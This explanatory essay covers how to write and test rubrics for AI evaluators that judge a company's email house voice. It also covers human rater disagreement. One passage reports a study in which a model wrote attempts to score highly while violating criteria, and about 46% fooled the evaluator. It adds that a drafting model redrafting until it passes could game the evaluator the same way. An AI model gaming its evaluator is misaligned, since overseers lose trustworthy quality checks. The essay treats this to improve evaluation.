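Anchor examples can make up for words that a criterion can't define. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o three scored essays (one good, one middling and one poor) and some context about the assignment. GPT-4o then agreed with people more on every criterion than when it was asked each question separately. For word choice in one set of essays, agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.55.

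The benefit depended on the model and on the examples. Llama 3.1, an open model, did worse on several criteria for the same essays when given the examples. The examples made little difference to GPT-4o on the instruction task, where they came from unrelated instructions. In another comparison, the researchers cut the number of example essays from 10–18 to three. GPT-4o's agreement with people fell significantly on the two essay topics where the original examples had come with explanations, and rose significantly on the topic where they hadn't. The explanations may have provided much of the benefit, although the rubrics differed in other ways too.

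For a house voice, this suggests choosing anchors from the same type of email and adding a sentence on why each passes or fails. The most useful anchors are close to the boundary between passing and failing. Chen and colleagues mention a method that reduced confusion between two scores by picking examples near the boundary between them. The "little nap" email is easy to remember but is little help in judging where joking begins.

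An evaluator can also mistake an incidental feature of the examples for the fault itself. If every failing sample contains "Oops" or an exclamation mark, the evaluator may reject emails for containing those and miss a deadpan joke. Pairs of examples that differ only in the fault reduce this risk, and the rubric writer can make them by adding the fault to approved emails. Those emails shouldn't come from the held-out set, because the evaluator would then be tested on some emails whose correct verdicts it had already seen.

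### Exceptions and reasons

Exceptions keep a criterion from rejecting work that the people who hold the norm accept. The editor who banned requests for praise had no objection to feedback forms. Without an exception for them, an evaluator could reject every email with a survey link. But each exception makes the criterion longer and gives writers another way around it.

Roy and colleagues measured how easy it is to get around criteria. For each criterion, one model wrote 500 attempts to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. A second model scored them, and a third, which couldn't see the scores, judged which were exploits. About 46% of the attempts fooled the evaluator. Precise wording contributed to the problem by giving the attacking model a clear target.

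A model then repaired the criteria using a fixed set of edits. It could add a condition for when the criterion applies, name something that earns no credit, cap the score when a particular fault is present, or replace an abstract word with something observable. Each criterion had to stay within 150 words. The success rate fell to 36%, and agreement between evaluators barely changed. All of these figures depend on models judging models, and people agreed with only about 73% of the exploits that the third model identified.

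If the invented company has a language model redraft emails until they pass, the effect could be similar to an attack on the evaluator, even though nobody there is attacking it. For example, a model told not to ask for praise might write, "Our developers would be over the moon if this made your day."

Giving the reason for a criterion helps the evaluator decide such cases. The editors object to requests for praise because customers shouldn't have to look after the company's feelings, and the sentence about the developers is plainly a request to do so. But an evaluator might also use the reason to excuse a draft that clearly fails the criterion. The rubric writer therefore puts the reason after the criterion and adds that the evaluator should use it only for cases that the criterion and its exception don't settle.

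### Why some criteria have to be gates

The invented company's price-rise emails have to do more than sound right. Its contracts require them to tell customers that they can cancel without a fee. The rubric writer gives each criterion a weight and sets the pass mark at 6 out of 8, then tries a draft that leaves out the disclosure:

| Criterion for price-rise emails (invented) | Weight | Draft without the disclosure |
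|---|---|---|
| States the new price and when it starts | 3 | 3 |
| Says that customers can cancel without a fee | 2 | 0 |
| Meets all three voice criteria | 2 | 2 |
| Puts the price rise in the first sentence | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **8** | **6** |

The draft passes. Giving the disclosure more weight, even 100 points, wouldn't prevent this, because the other three criteria would still add up to 6. If the pass mark were raised to 7, the draft would fail, but so would every draft that meets everything except the voice criteria.

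When a rubric adds up points, a criterion is essential only if all the others together fall short of the pass mark. The rubric writer could make the disclosure essential by giving it 10 points and setting the pass mark at 14, but nobody reading those numbers would guess the reason for them. A gate has the same effect and makes the requirement explicit: the email must include the disclosure and earn at least 4 of the other 6 points.

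Adding up points makes sense only if strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. This is often true of criteria for house voice, where giving each criterion one point is still a reasonable start, but strength elsewhere can't make up for breaching a legal duty.

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, applies this reasoning to professional work. The benchmark has 223 tasks, each with five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. In one task, a manager needs an improvement plan for an engineer who has sued a former employer. If the plan relies on feedback from colleagues, the engineer can argue in court that they conspired against him, however good the rest of it is. Maloo's scoring rule therefore begins with a gate:

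score = 0 if any mandatory criterion fails

score = 0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i* otherwise

Here *g* and *i* are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the work meets. Answers that scored zero still met about half of these optional criteria, so an average would have given substantial credit to polished work on the wrong problem. The evaluator receives one criterion at a time, which keeps it from discounting a serious fault because the rest of the work is good.

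Gates can reject good drafts when the evaluator makes mistakes. If it wrongly fails 5% of good drafts on each of five gates, and the mistakes are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of good drafts. The invented company should keep gates for faults that the editors would never accept and that an evaluator can detect reliably, such as a missing disclosure. A joke in an outage email may be just as unacceptable to the editors, but the evaluator is more likely to misjudge it, so the company should test that criterion before making it a gate.

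### Whether more detail helps

Detailed rubrics take time to write, and some evidence suggests that they make little difference. Murugadoss and colleagues tested models from 2024 on 34 quality criteria from eight public datasets. Some prompts asked only for a general quality score, others named a criterion, such as "fluency", and the most detailed ones added a definition and a description of each score. Overall, the full rubrics improved correlation with human scores by at most 4%. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was 0.414 when asked for a general score, 0.468 when given the criterion's name and 0.469 when given the full rubric.

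A house rubric may still be worth writing despite these results. Models have seen fluency and coherence many times in training, so defining them adds little. Detail helped more with unusual criteria. On a set of stories with less conventional criteria, the average correlation across models rose from 0.273 with only the criterion's name to 0.340 with the full rubric. The group of criteria about how engaging a text is improved the most. A private house voice has more in common with these criteria than with fluency.

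Detail helped Dhole's physicians more because their criteria included facts about the case that a general quality leaves out. For a woman in labor at a rural health post, for instance, they wanted the answer to say that staff would arrange an urgent transfer. When Dhole had a model write the criteria without examples, they were sensible but generic, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores from the physicians' criteria. Showing the model physicians' criteria for similar questions raised the correlation to as much as 0.55 but also increased repetition. The invented company could likewise show a model its criteria for similar emails when it needs criteria for a new type.

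Rubrics had less to add in the tests by Roy and colleagues, which covered general preferences that a capable model has mostly learned already. The smallest of the three evaluators did worse with the improved version of the team's own rubric than with no rubric. Detailed rubrics can also distract an evaluator. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which they helped on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they included irrelevant criteria.

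In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) let models write their own evaluation criteria. The models wrote clear criteria that suited the task and applied them consistently, though less reliably when the task required factual knowledge. But models differed in the criteria they wrote and in how they applied them, so a consistent evaluator may just be following its own idea of quality.

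Detail seems to help when it gives the evaluator something relevant that it doesn't already know. The invented company can check this on the 100 drafts it set aside for writing the rubric. It can run the evaluator with only the question "Is this warm but not chummy?", then with the three criteria, and then with the criteria and samples, leaving out any draft that supplied a sample. If the first version matches the editors' judgments as well as the third, the extra text isn't helping.

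### What published style guides leave to taste

Many organizations have already written down part of their voice. Their guides mix instructions that a model could check with others that assume the reader has taste:

| Guide | Easy to check | Presupposes taste |
|---|---|---|
| Mailchimp, an email marketing company | No exclamation marks in failure messages | Humor should be dry and subtle |
| GOV.UK, the British government's website | Look again at sentences of more than 25 words | Use plain English that suits the reader |
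| The Economist, a weekly newspaper | Write simple numbers up to ten as words, with listed exceptions | Don't be too chatty |

Ordinary code can count the words in a sentence, so that check doesn't need a language model. Other rules need both. The GOV.UK guide tells writers to avoid "deliver" for abstract things such as improvements, but allows it for pizzas, post and services. Code can find the word, but a language model is needed to tell which sense the writer means. The GOV.UK rule is a good pattern for house rules because it names the word, the problem and the exception.

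Mailchimp also describes its humor as weird but not inappropriate, which has the same form as "warm but not chummy". Both phrases name a quality and an excess but don't define the line between them. New writers can manage with such phrases because they can read old emails and ask colleagues. An evaluator may also do fairly well with Mailchimp's version, since the guide and many examples of the company's writing are public and have probably appeared in the evaluator's training data, but the invented company can't count on that.

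### Rules, standards and open texture

In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow compares a law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour with a law against driving at an excessive speed. The first is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what it forbids. The second is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

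By this reasoning, the invented company should write detailed criteria for outage emails, which it sends most weeks, and leave a merger announcement to its editors. The choice is less clear with an AI evaluator, which can apply a standard like "not chummy" to a thousand drafts for very little money. But its verdicts vary with the model and the wording of the request.

Even a rule can't settle every case. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty "open texture". He argued that it arises because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't fully decided what they want. For example, they may not have to choose between a quiet park and children's enjoyment until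 someone brings a toy car.

The invented company faces a case like the toy car when a writer submits an outage email with plain, accurate text and a small drawing of a sleeping server at the top. Under the criterion, the email must not joke about the problem. The editors were thinking only of words when they approved the criterion, and when the rubric writer asks them about the drawing, they disagree with each other. They had no settled view to describe, so a better description of their norm wouldn't have helped.

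In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues (2025) apply legal remedies for ambiguity to the written principles that govern AI systems. They revise ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement between interpreters, as a legislature might amend a law, and add instructions for interpreting the rules, like the principles courts use to read statutes. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both methods made the judgments of a panel of interpreters significantly more consistent. Consistency is a limited goal, since interpreters can all agree on a reading that the people who wrote the rule would reject.

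The rubric writer uses both remedies. After the editors decide that the drawing counts as a joke, he adds "in words or pictures" to the criterion. He also tells the evaluator that if the criterion, its exception and its reason don't settle a later case, it should send the draft to an editor and note which word was unclear.

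## Revising the rubric against graded work and testing the evaluator

Because of the drawing of the sleeping server, the invented company's editors had to decide a question they had never considered. Such cases are common once people start grading real work by written criteria, so the rubric writer should treat the first version as a draft, improve it over several rounds of grading, and then test it on work that wasn't used to write it.

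### Criteria drift

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, gave the name criteria drift to the way grading changes people's criteria. They noticed it while testing EvalGen, a tool they had built to help developers check what a language model produces from a given prompt. EvalGen works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to.
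2. For each criterion, GPT-4 writes several candidate checks. Some are short programs, and others are instructions for an AI evaluator.
3. While the tool runs these checks, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs up or down.
4. The tool keeps the check for each criterion that agrees best with the developer's grades.
5. A report card shows what share of the bad outputs the checks caught, and what share of the good ones they wrongly failed.

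Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The task for GPT-3.5 Turbo was to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Seven participants began with criteria, mostly ones the tool suggested, and the other two graded some outputs first.

As they graded, participants wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two started with a rule that every entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output they decided it was enough if most were. Another noticed that the model sometimes returned "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", had to rethink what the rule about hashtags meant, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

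Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria by grading. They conclude that nobody can fully determine the criteria beforehand. They also doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because participants were adapting them to the outputs they saw, and a product keeps producing new outputs. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep courts from ever fully settling a standard.

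The same observation may also mean that participants who adapt their criteria to the outputs are getting used to what the model can do, rather than finding out what they want. Relaxing "all" to "most" looks a lot like this. Szymanski and colleagues left a similar question open about the experts and lay users who revised their criteria after reading answers. The difference matters to the invented company because an editor who grades fifty jokey drafts in a row might learn exactly which jokes she objects to, or might just stop minding mild ones.

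The EvalGen study can't settle which explanation is right, because it covered nine people and one short task, and nobody graded the same outputs again later without seeing the first grades. A test with fresh samples would help. Two editors at the invented company whose grades closely agreed beforehand could each revise the criteria after grading a different batch, one of mostly poor drafts and the other of mostly ordinary ones. The rubric writer would then apply both sets of criteria to a third batch. The two sets should produce similar verdicts if grading brings out a norm the editors share, but the set based on poor drafts should be more lenient if the editors are fitting the criteria to the drafts they happen to grade.

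Blind regrading tests whether an editor's standard has changed. The rubric writer mixes some old drafts in with new ones and hides the earlier verdicts. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) used a similar design, in which scientists rated research ideas in two waves and rated some control ideas both times. The researchers subtracted the change in each scientist's control ratings from that scientist's second-wave ratings of AI-generated ideas. If an editor passes 10 of 20 old drafts the first time and 13 the second, she has probably become more lenient. A similar rise in her pass rate for new drafts would then not be evidence that the writing had improved.

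Both explanations are probably right some of the time. Adding a criterion for a fault nobody had imagined looks like discovering part of the standard, but loosening a rule the model keeps breaking looks like fitting the rubric to the model's output. A rubric writer should therefore ask for a reason whenever a revision makes a criterion easier to pass.

### The revision cycle

Criteria drift is a good reason to revise the rubric and grade work at the same time. At the invented company, each round goes like this:

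1. **Grade.** An editor marks a batch of drafts as pass or fail without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.
2. **Write a critique.** For each draft, she writes a sentence or two explaining her verdict.
3. **Compare.** The evaluator judges the same drafts, and the rubric writer lists those on which it disagrees with her.
4. **Classify.** He works out the cause of each mismatch.
5. **Revise.** He changes the rubric only where the rubric was at fault.
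6. **Regrade.** The evaluator judges the whole batch again, including drafts it got right before, because a change that fixes one verdict can spoil another. The editor looks again at drafts affected by a changed criterion.

The fourth step determines what to change. Mismatches have four common causes, each with its own remedy (the examples are invented):

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
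| Missing criterion | An editor rejects an outage email that blames the company's hosting supplier, and no criterion mentions blaming suppliers | Add a criterion |
| Vague wording | The evaluator accepts "This may affect your workflow" as saying how the news affects the customer's work | Require the email to name a task or document |
| Human slip | An editor overlooks a joke in the last line of a long email | Correct her verdict and leave the rubric alone |
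| Evaluator error | The evaluator fails "No payments were lost" for playing down the problem, although it is true and the exception allows it | Add an anchor example, or try another model |

When an editor and the evaluator disagree about a draft, the rubric writer first shows the editor the draft again a few days later, without either verdict, to check whether her decision was a slip. If she stands by it, he reads her critique. If the critique mentions something the rubric doesn't cover, the rubric is missing a criterion. Otherwise, he asks a colleague from outside the team to apply the relevant criterion. If the colleague reads it the way the evaluator did, the problem is probably the wording. If the colleague reads it as the editors meant it, the problem is probably the evaluator.

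In the EvalGen study, vague wording caused a mismatch that more grading couldn't fix. Two participants had a rule against hashtags, and the tool gave both a check for the "#" character. This suited the participant who wanted "Nike" without the symbol. The other participant wanted the model to ignore anything that appeared as a hashtag, so every version of the check was wrong for that purpose.

Critiques are also more useful when read side by side. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which describes a later scoring tool called Attune, argues that a rubric writer has to identify both what pieces with the same score have in common and what separates them from pieces with other scores.

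### How well published versions work

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies with evaluation, calls his version of the cycle "critique shadowing". In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* (2024), on hamel.dev, he advises finding the one expert whose judgment matters most and having that person pass or fail each output and write a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. Some of these critiques become examples in the evaluator's instructions. He starts with about 30 outputs and continues until he sees no new kinds of failure.

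At Honeycomb, a software company, Husain used this method to build an evaluator for database queries that an AI assistant had written. After three rounds, the evaluator agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, more than 90% of the time. About half the queries were bad, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with him only about half the time. Carter said reading the evaluator's reasoning "made me realize I wasn't being consistent" about some unusual cases.

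That is a good result, but the figure is probably inflated. Carter filled in a spreadsheet that already showed the evaluator's verdicts and critiques, which may have influenced his own. Husain doesn't say how many queries the figure covers or whether the evaluator had seen any of them before. Database queries are also easier to check than the tone of an email.

A language model can also evaluate the rubric itself. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that scores a piece of writing against the user's rubric and explains why it didn't score higher. The tool does the same for the rubric, using a "rubric of rubrics" that covers whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the language is descriptive. In one experiment, 36 people designed rubrics for advertising copy and public speaking. Those with the full tool ended with an average score of 86.3 out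 of 100, compared with 79.7 for those who saw only the scores on the rubric of rubrics and 78.4 for those who received general comments.

A language model gave those scores using the same rubric of rubrics that had guided the first two groups. The full tool also scored higher, by about six points, under a second method that didn't use this rubric, but a model did that scoring too. Bai and colleagues checked the tool's essay scores against those of two English tutors and found that the total scores agreed closely, but they didn't make the same check for rubrics. A rubric of rubrics can reveal vague levels, but not whether the criteria express a particular house's norm. A clear, well-graded criterion against semicolons would score well whether or not the house objects to them.

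In one part of the study, six people wrote a rubric, used it to grade a piece of writing, and then revised it. They went through an average of 1.9 rounds of revision before they were satisfied. One of them realized that the "organization" criterion was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another found it overwhelming to think about the quality of the rubric and the essay at the same time, which is a reason to let editors grade while someone else revises the rubric.

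*Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment* (Choma, Sankaranarayanan and Cherukuri, 2025) describes Amazon's four-phase framework for judging AI-written training material. The team collects experts' feedback, a language model turns it into scoring rubrics, an AI evaluator applies them, and experts then rate the same material without seeing the evaluator's scores. The team studies the disagreements and revises until agreement passes a threshold. Choma et al. recommend a higher threshold when the experts' own scores vary less.

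In the first round of results from Choma and colleagues, which covered 13 samples with 60 expert ratings, the evaluator's scores had a correlation of 0.31 with the experts' and were slightly too high. That correlation means one set of scores accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other, although Choma and colleagues call the alignment promising. The weak correlation shows why a first rubric needs revising, but they report no later figures to show how much revision helped.

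### When to stop revising

An agreement threshold is a poor stopping rule on its own, because a rubric writer can reach it by fitting the criteria to the same few drafts. The invented company therefore revises its rubric first against the 100 drafts it set aside for writing the rubric, then against new batches of 30 as writers submit them. It stops when two new batches in a row lead to no new or changed criteria.

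If a fault appears in 5% of drafts, the chance that it appears in none of those 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. For a fault in 1% of drafts, the chance is about 55%. The rule should therefore catch most common faults, but rare ones will keep turning up after the evaluator is in use. The company also sets a limit of eight batches. If the criteria are still changing by then, the editors may be disagreeing with one another, which more rewording won't solve.

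The rubric writer then freezes the rubric, the anchor examples, the instructions, and the exact model version and settings before running the evaluator on the 200 held-out drafts for the first time. If he revises a criterion to fix the evaluator's mistakes on those drafts, he needs a new held-out set to test the next version, because the old one has helped shape the rubric.

Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* also recommends a "final exam" on unseen work, but with only 15 to 20 samples. If four of 20 drafts are bad and the evaluator catches three of them, that result is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

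### Working through the test

The verdict of at least two of the three invented editors counts as correct. By that standard, 40 of the 200 held-out drafts are unacceptable. The evaluator's results (also invented) are:

| | Evaluator flags | Evaluator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Editors reject** | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| **Editors accept** | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| **Total** | 46 | 154 | 200 |

The evaluator is right about 30 + 144 = 174 drafts, so its accuracy is 87%. That is only 7 points above the 80% it would score by passing every draft. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.62.

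The two kinds of mistake affect different people. The evaluator catches 30 of the 40 bad drafts (75%), so customers would receive the other 10 if nobody else checked them. An editor who reads just the 46 flagged drafts has 77% less to read, but only 30 of them (65%) are bad, so she reads 16 good drafts unnecessarily.

The Chrome guide advises deciding which mistake is worse before setting targets. For toxic slogans, it sets a target of catching every one, even if that means some false alarms. For brand fit, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. An organization should also expect the share of correct flags to change with the quality of the work. If the invented company's writers improved until only 5% of drafts were bad, and the evaluator's error rates stayed the same, 72% of its flags would be wrong, and editors might wrongly conclude that the evaluator had got worse.

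### Correcting the failure rate

The invented company would also like to use the evaluator to track how many drafts are unacceptable. It flags 23% of the held-out drafts, while the true figure is 20%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting such figures with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

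true failure rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of bad drafts that the evaluator flags (0.75), and specificity is the share of good drafts that it passes (0.90). The calculation is then:

(0.23 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.13 / 0.65 = 0.20

The evaluator would flag 10% of drafts even if they were all good, so the numerator subtracts 0.10 from the flag rate. Each additional percentage point of bad drafts raises the flag rate by only 0.65 points, so the formula divides by 0.65 to get the share of drafts that are bad.

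The answer has to be 20% here because the error rates come from the same 200 drafts. The formula becomes useful with new drafts that nobody has graded. If the evaluator flags 15% of the next 1,000, the corrected failure rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 8%, which is about half the raw figure. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high when fewer than about 29% of drafts are bad, and too low when more are.

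The corrected figure is uncertain. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the flag rate and the evaluator's measured error rates. For the 1,000 new drafts, the interval runs from 0% to about 15%. Roughly three-quarters of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity on only 160 good drafts. Having the editors grade more good drafts would therefore narrow the interval more than running the evaluator on another 1,000 new drafts.

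The correction also assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes at the same rate on new work, which may not be true. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured evaluators by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for an evaluator no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one evaluator scored 0.38 when judging answers from one model but only 0.09 when judging answers from another. In these tests, a correction that used the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

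The same could happen at the invented company if a language model began writing drafts. Suppose 25% of the model's drafts are bad, compared with 20% of human writers' drafts. The model's jokes are subtler, so the evaluator catches only half of its bad drafts, and it still wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. It flags 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 20% of the model's drafts. The correction based on human drafts turns this into 15%, so the model appears to write better emails than people. To compare them fairly, the editors would have to grade a sample of the model's drafts as well.

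### What evaluators still get wrong

Evaluators in 2026 still make many mistakes, and they make more on some criteria than on others. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash judge 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria. It matched the reference answer 87% of the time on factual accuracy, a yes-or-no question. On four criteria with graded levels, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it matched only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one level. Its scores were too generous overall. Because error rates can differ this much, a company should measure them for each criterion separately. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so it doesn't show that yes-or-no questions are always easier.

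Adding five graded answers as examples to the evaluator's instructions raised its accuracy slightly, from 78.0% to 80.7%, on 819 judgments about chemistry students' answers. The change corrected 54 judgments but made 32 correct ones wrong, so even a helpful revision is worth checking against cases the evaluator used to get right.

Trusting several evaluators when they agree, as is often suggested, works well only if they make different mistakes. In September 2026, the same two researchers began testing this with evaluators of very different designs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the results. It compares three language models with Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All four judged the same 5,003 pairs of a piece of work and a criterion, which people had already judged.

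The researchers examined the 84 wrong answers on graded criteria that Jev was most confident about. The three language models repeated 96.0% of these errors, compared with about 50.3% expected if the mistakes were independent. They also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, compared with an expected 47.9%. On every set of work with graded criteria, the evaluators agreed with one another more than they agreed with people.

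Some of these "errors" may not be errors, since most of Jev's confident mistakes on work rated by several people were on cases that had divided the raters. But Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, which a house rubric is meant to supply. On essays by language learners, people gave 36.3% of their ratings at the top two levels, while Jev and the three language models each gave no more than 4.2%. If the criteria leave out how generous raters usually are, every evaluator that relies on them is likely to miss it. Evaluators don't have to share these errors, though. The Decider came close to the human raters' accuracy on the same essays, but the researchers can't explain why it did better.

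Shared errors reduce what a panel of models is worth. If *K* evaluators have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent ones:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Ten evaluators with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent evaluators. Adding more at the same correlation can never raise this number above 1 / 0.2 = 5. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten models was equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model families or prompts did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to about two.

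The accuracy gains from combining models are correspondingly small. The best three-model jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single model by 0.06 percentage points, and letting models debate made them worse. Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury that was reliably more accurate than the best single evaluator. They also had a decision model settle the cases it was confident about and pass the rest to a language model. This cut costs but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points when they used the cheaper language models.

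Another editor's verdicts will therefore probably help the invented company more than verdicts from another five models. Disagreement between two models is still an easy way to find drafts that a person needs to look at. But agreement between models is weak evidence that a draft is fine, so the editors also read a random sample of the drafts that every model passed.

### When to test again

A test result applies only to the rubric, evaluator and kind of work tested. The most obvious reason to repeat the test is a new model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can update or retire models without notice, so a company may not know that its evaluator has changed.

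A sudden rise in flags could mean that the evaluator has become stricter or that the writing has got worse. *Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to tell the two apart, and changes the evaluator by substituting a smaller model or by instructing it to choose the lower score when in doubt. A company can do a simple check by running the evaluator on the same old drafts every month. If it flags 35 of 100 where it used to flag 23, the evaluator has changed. If it still flags 23 but flags on new drafts have risen, the new drafts are different.

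New products and new kinds of email need fresh grading, because neither the rubric nor the test covered them. If the invented company starts sending security warnings, for example, the editors can't tell from the old results whether the evaluator will mistake necessary urgency for a breach of the calm house voice. They should grade a sample of these warnings before the evaluator screens any.

Staff turnover is easier to overlook because it doesn't change the software. At the invented company, each new editor marks 40 old drafts without seeing the earlier verdicts. If she disagrees with many of those verdicts, the company has to find out whether she is still learning the norm or the norm is changing.

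## When the people who hold the norm disagree

Editors who have worked together for years also disagree, usually by more than their managers expect. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote *Noise* (2021) about this problem, which they define as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes it as a fault of systems that should speak with "one voice", such as courts and insurers. A publication with a house voice has the same aim.

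Their best-known evidence comes from a "noise audit" they ran at an insurance company. In Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman recalls that the company wrote up realistic, routine cases, and 50 people read a case and put a dollar value on it. To compare two underwriters, he divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise* gives the example of two quotes, $9,500 and $16,700. These differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, so the gap is 55%.

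*How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports a median gap of 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies. For claims adjusters, the gap was 43%. The 828 senior executives surveyed expected a median variation of only 10%. These errors don't cancel out, because a low quote may lose money and a high one may lose the customer.

Any organization can run a similar audit by having several people judge the same work independently, as the invented company did when its editors marked drafts without seeing one another's verdicts. An audit measures how much people disagree but doesn't explain why, and the remedy depends on the reason.

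### Finding the cause

Suppose two of the invented company's editors, the longest-serving one and the newest, grade 100 new drafts and split on 25 of them. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Two people may disagree about a case because they are inconsistent, and either might have given the opposite verdict on another day. They may also interpret a rule differently. For example, both might reject jokes about bad news, but only one considers planned maintenance bad news. Or they may have different values, as when one thinks jokes bring customers closer and the other thinks jokes waste customers' time.

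A single agreement score can't show why raters disagree. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) makes this point about Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of Cohen's kappa that works with any number of raters. A low alpha may mean that the raters made mistakes, that the task is subjective, or that the guidelines leave something out.

#### Regrading old drafts

Blind regrading measures inconsistency, and people often change their scores. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because they could come from as few as eight scores.

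In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first scores, but at 0.68 with each other's. The set included texts on which the annotators had first differed by more than 50 points, and these are probably harder than most to score consistently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study that found similar inconsistency among doctors. Pathologists who saw the same breast biopsy twice repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of borderline cases.

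At the invented company, each editor regrades the 100 drafts blind and reverses 8 of her own verdicts. To see how much of the disagreement this explains, suppose both editors have the same standard and each departs from it at random on a share *p* of readings. An editor contradicts herself when exactly one of her two readings is off:

chance of a reversal = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Two editors who share a standard disagree when exactly one of them misapplies it, which is as likely as one editor reversing their own judgment. The editors reversed themselves about 8 times in 100, so each misapplies the standard on about 4% of readings, and they should disagree about 8 times in 100. They disagreed on 25, so something else must explain the other 17 or so.

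#### Grouping the disputed drafts

The rubric writer lays out the 25 disputed drafts and finds that 18 contain jokes. This would mean little if most drafts contained jokes, so he also counts the jokes in the drafts on which the editors agreed:

| | Drafts | Editors split on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a joke** | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| **Without a joke** | 70 | 7 | 10% |

If inconsistency were the only cause, the editors would split on five or six of the 70 drafts without jokes on average, and on seven or more about a third of the time. The seven splits among those drafts are therefore no reason to look for another disputed rule. Among the 30 drafts with jokes, inconsistency would explain only two or three of the 18 splits.

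In 17 of the 18 splits, the longest-serving editor rejected the draft and the newest passed it. This pattern also suggests that the splits weren't random slips, which would have gone both ways.

The same kind of grouping explained a dispute among examiners for the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners graded the same 15 answers, five to each of three questions. Agreement (alpha) was only 0.36 overall, but it was 0.75 on two of the questions taken together and −0.34, worse than chance, on the other.

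Three answers to that question accounted for most of the disagreement. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decides the case, and the official grading regulation doesn't specify how to treat that omission. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them 6 to 8. The examiners had written the questions and model answers themselves but had not compared their grading beforehand. The alpha values are imprecise because they are based on 15 answers, but the gap on those three is clear from the scores.

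#### Comparing reasons

Grouping can locate a disputed rule, but it doesn't show whether the editors read the rule differently or want different things. To find out, the rubric writer asks each editor what the criterion requires in each disputed draft and whether the draft should go out.

He takes these questions from *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that groups use to write policies together. Users label what the current policy would do in a particular case and vote separately on what should happen. If two editors agree on what should happen but not on what the criterion requires, the problem is the wording. If they agree on what it requires but still want different outcomes, they have different values.

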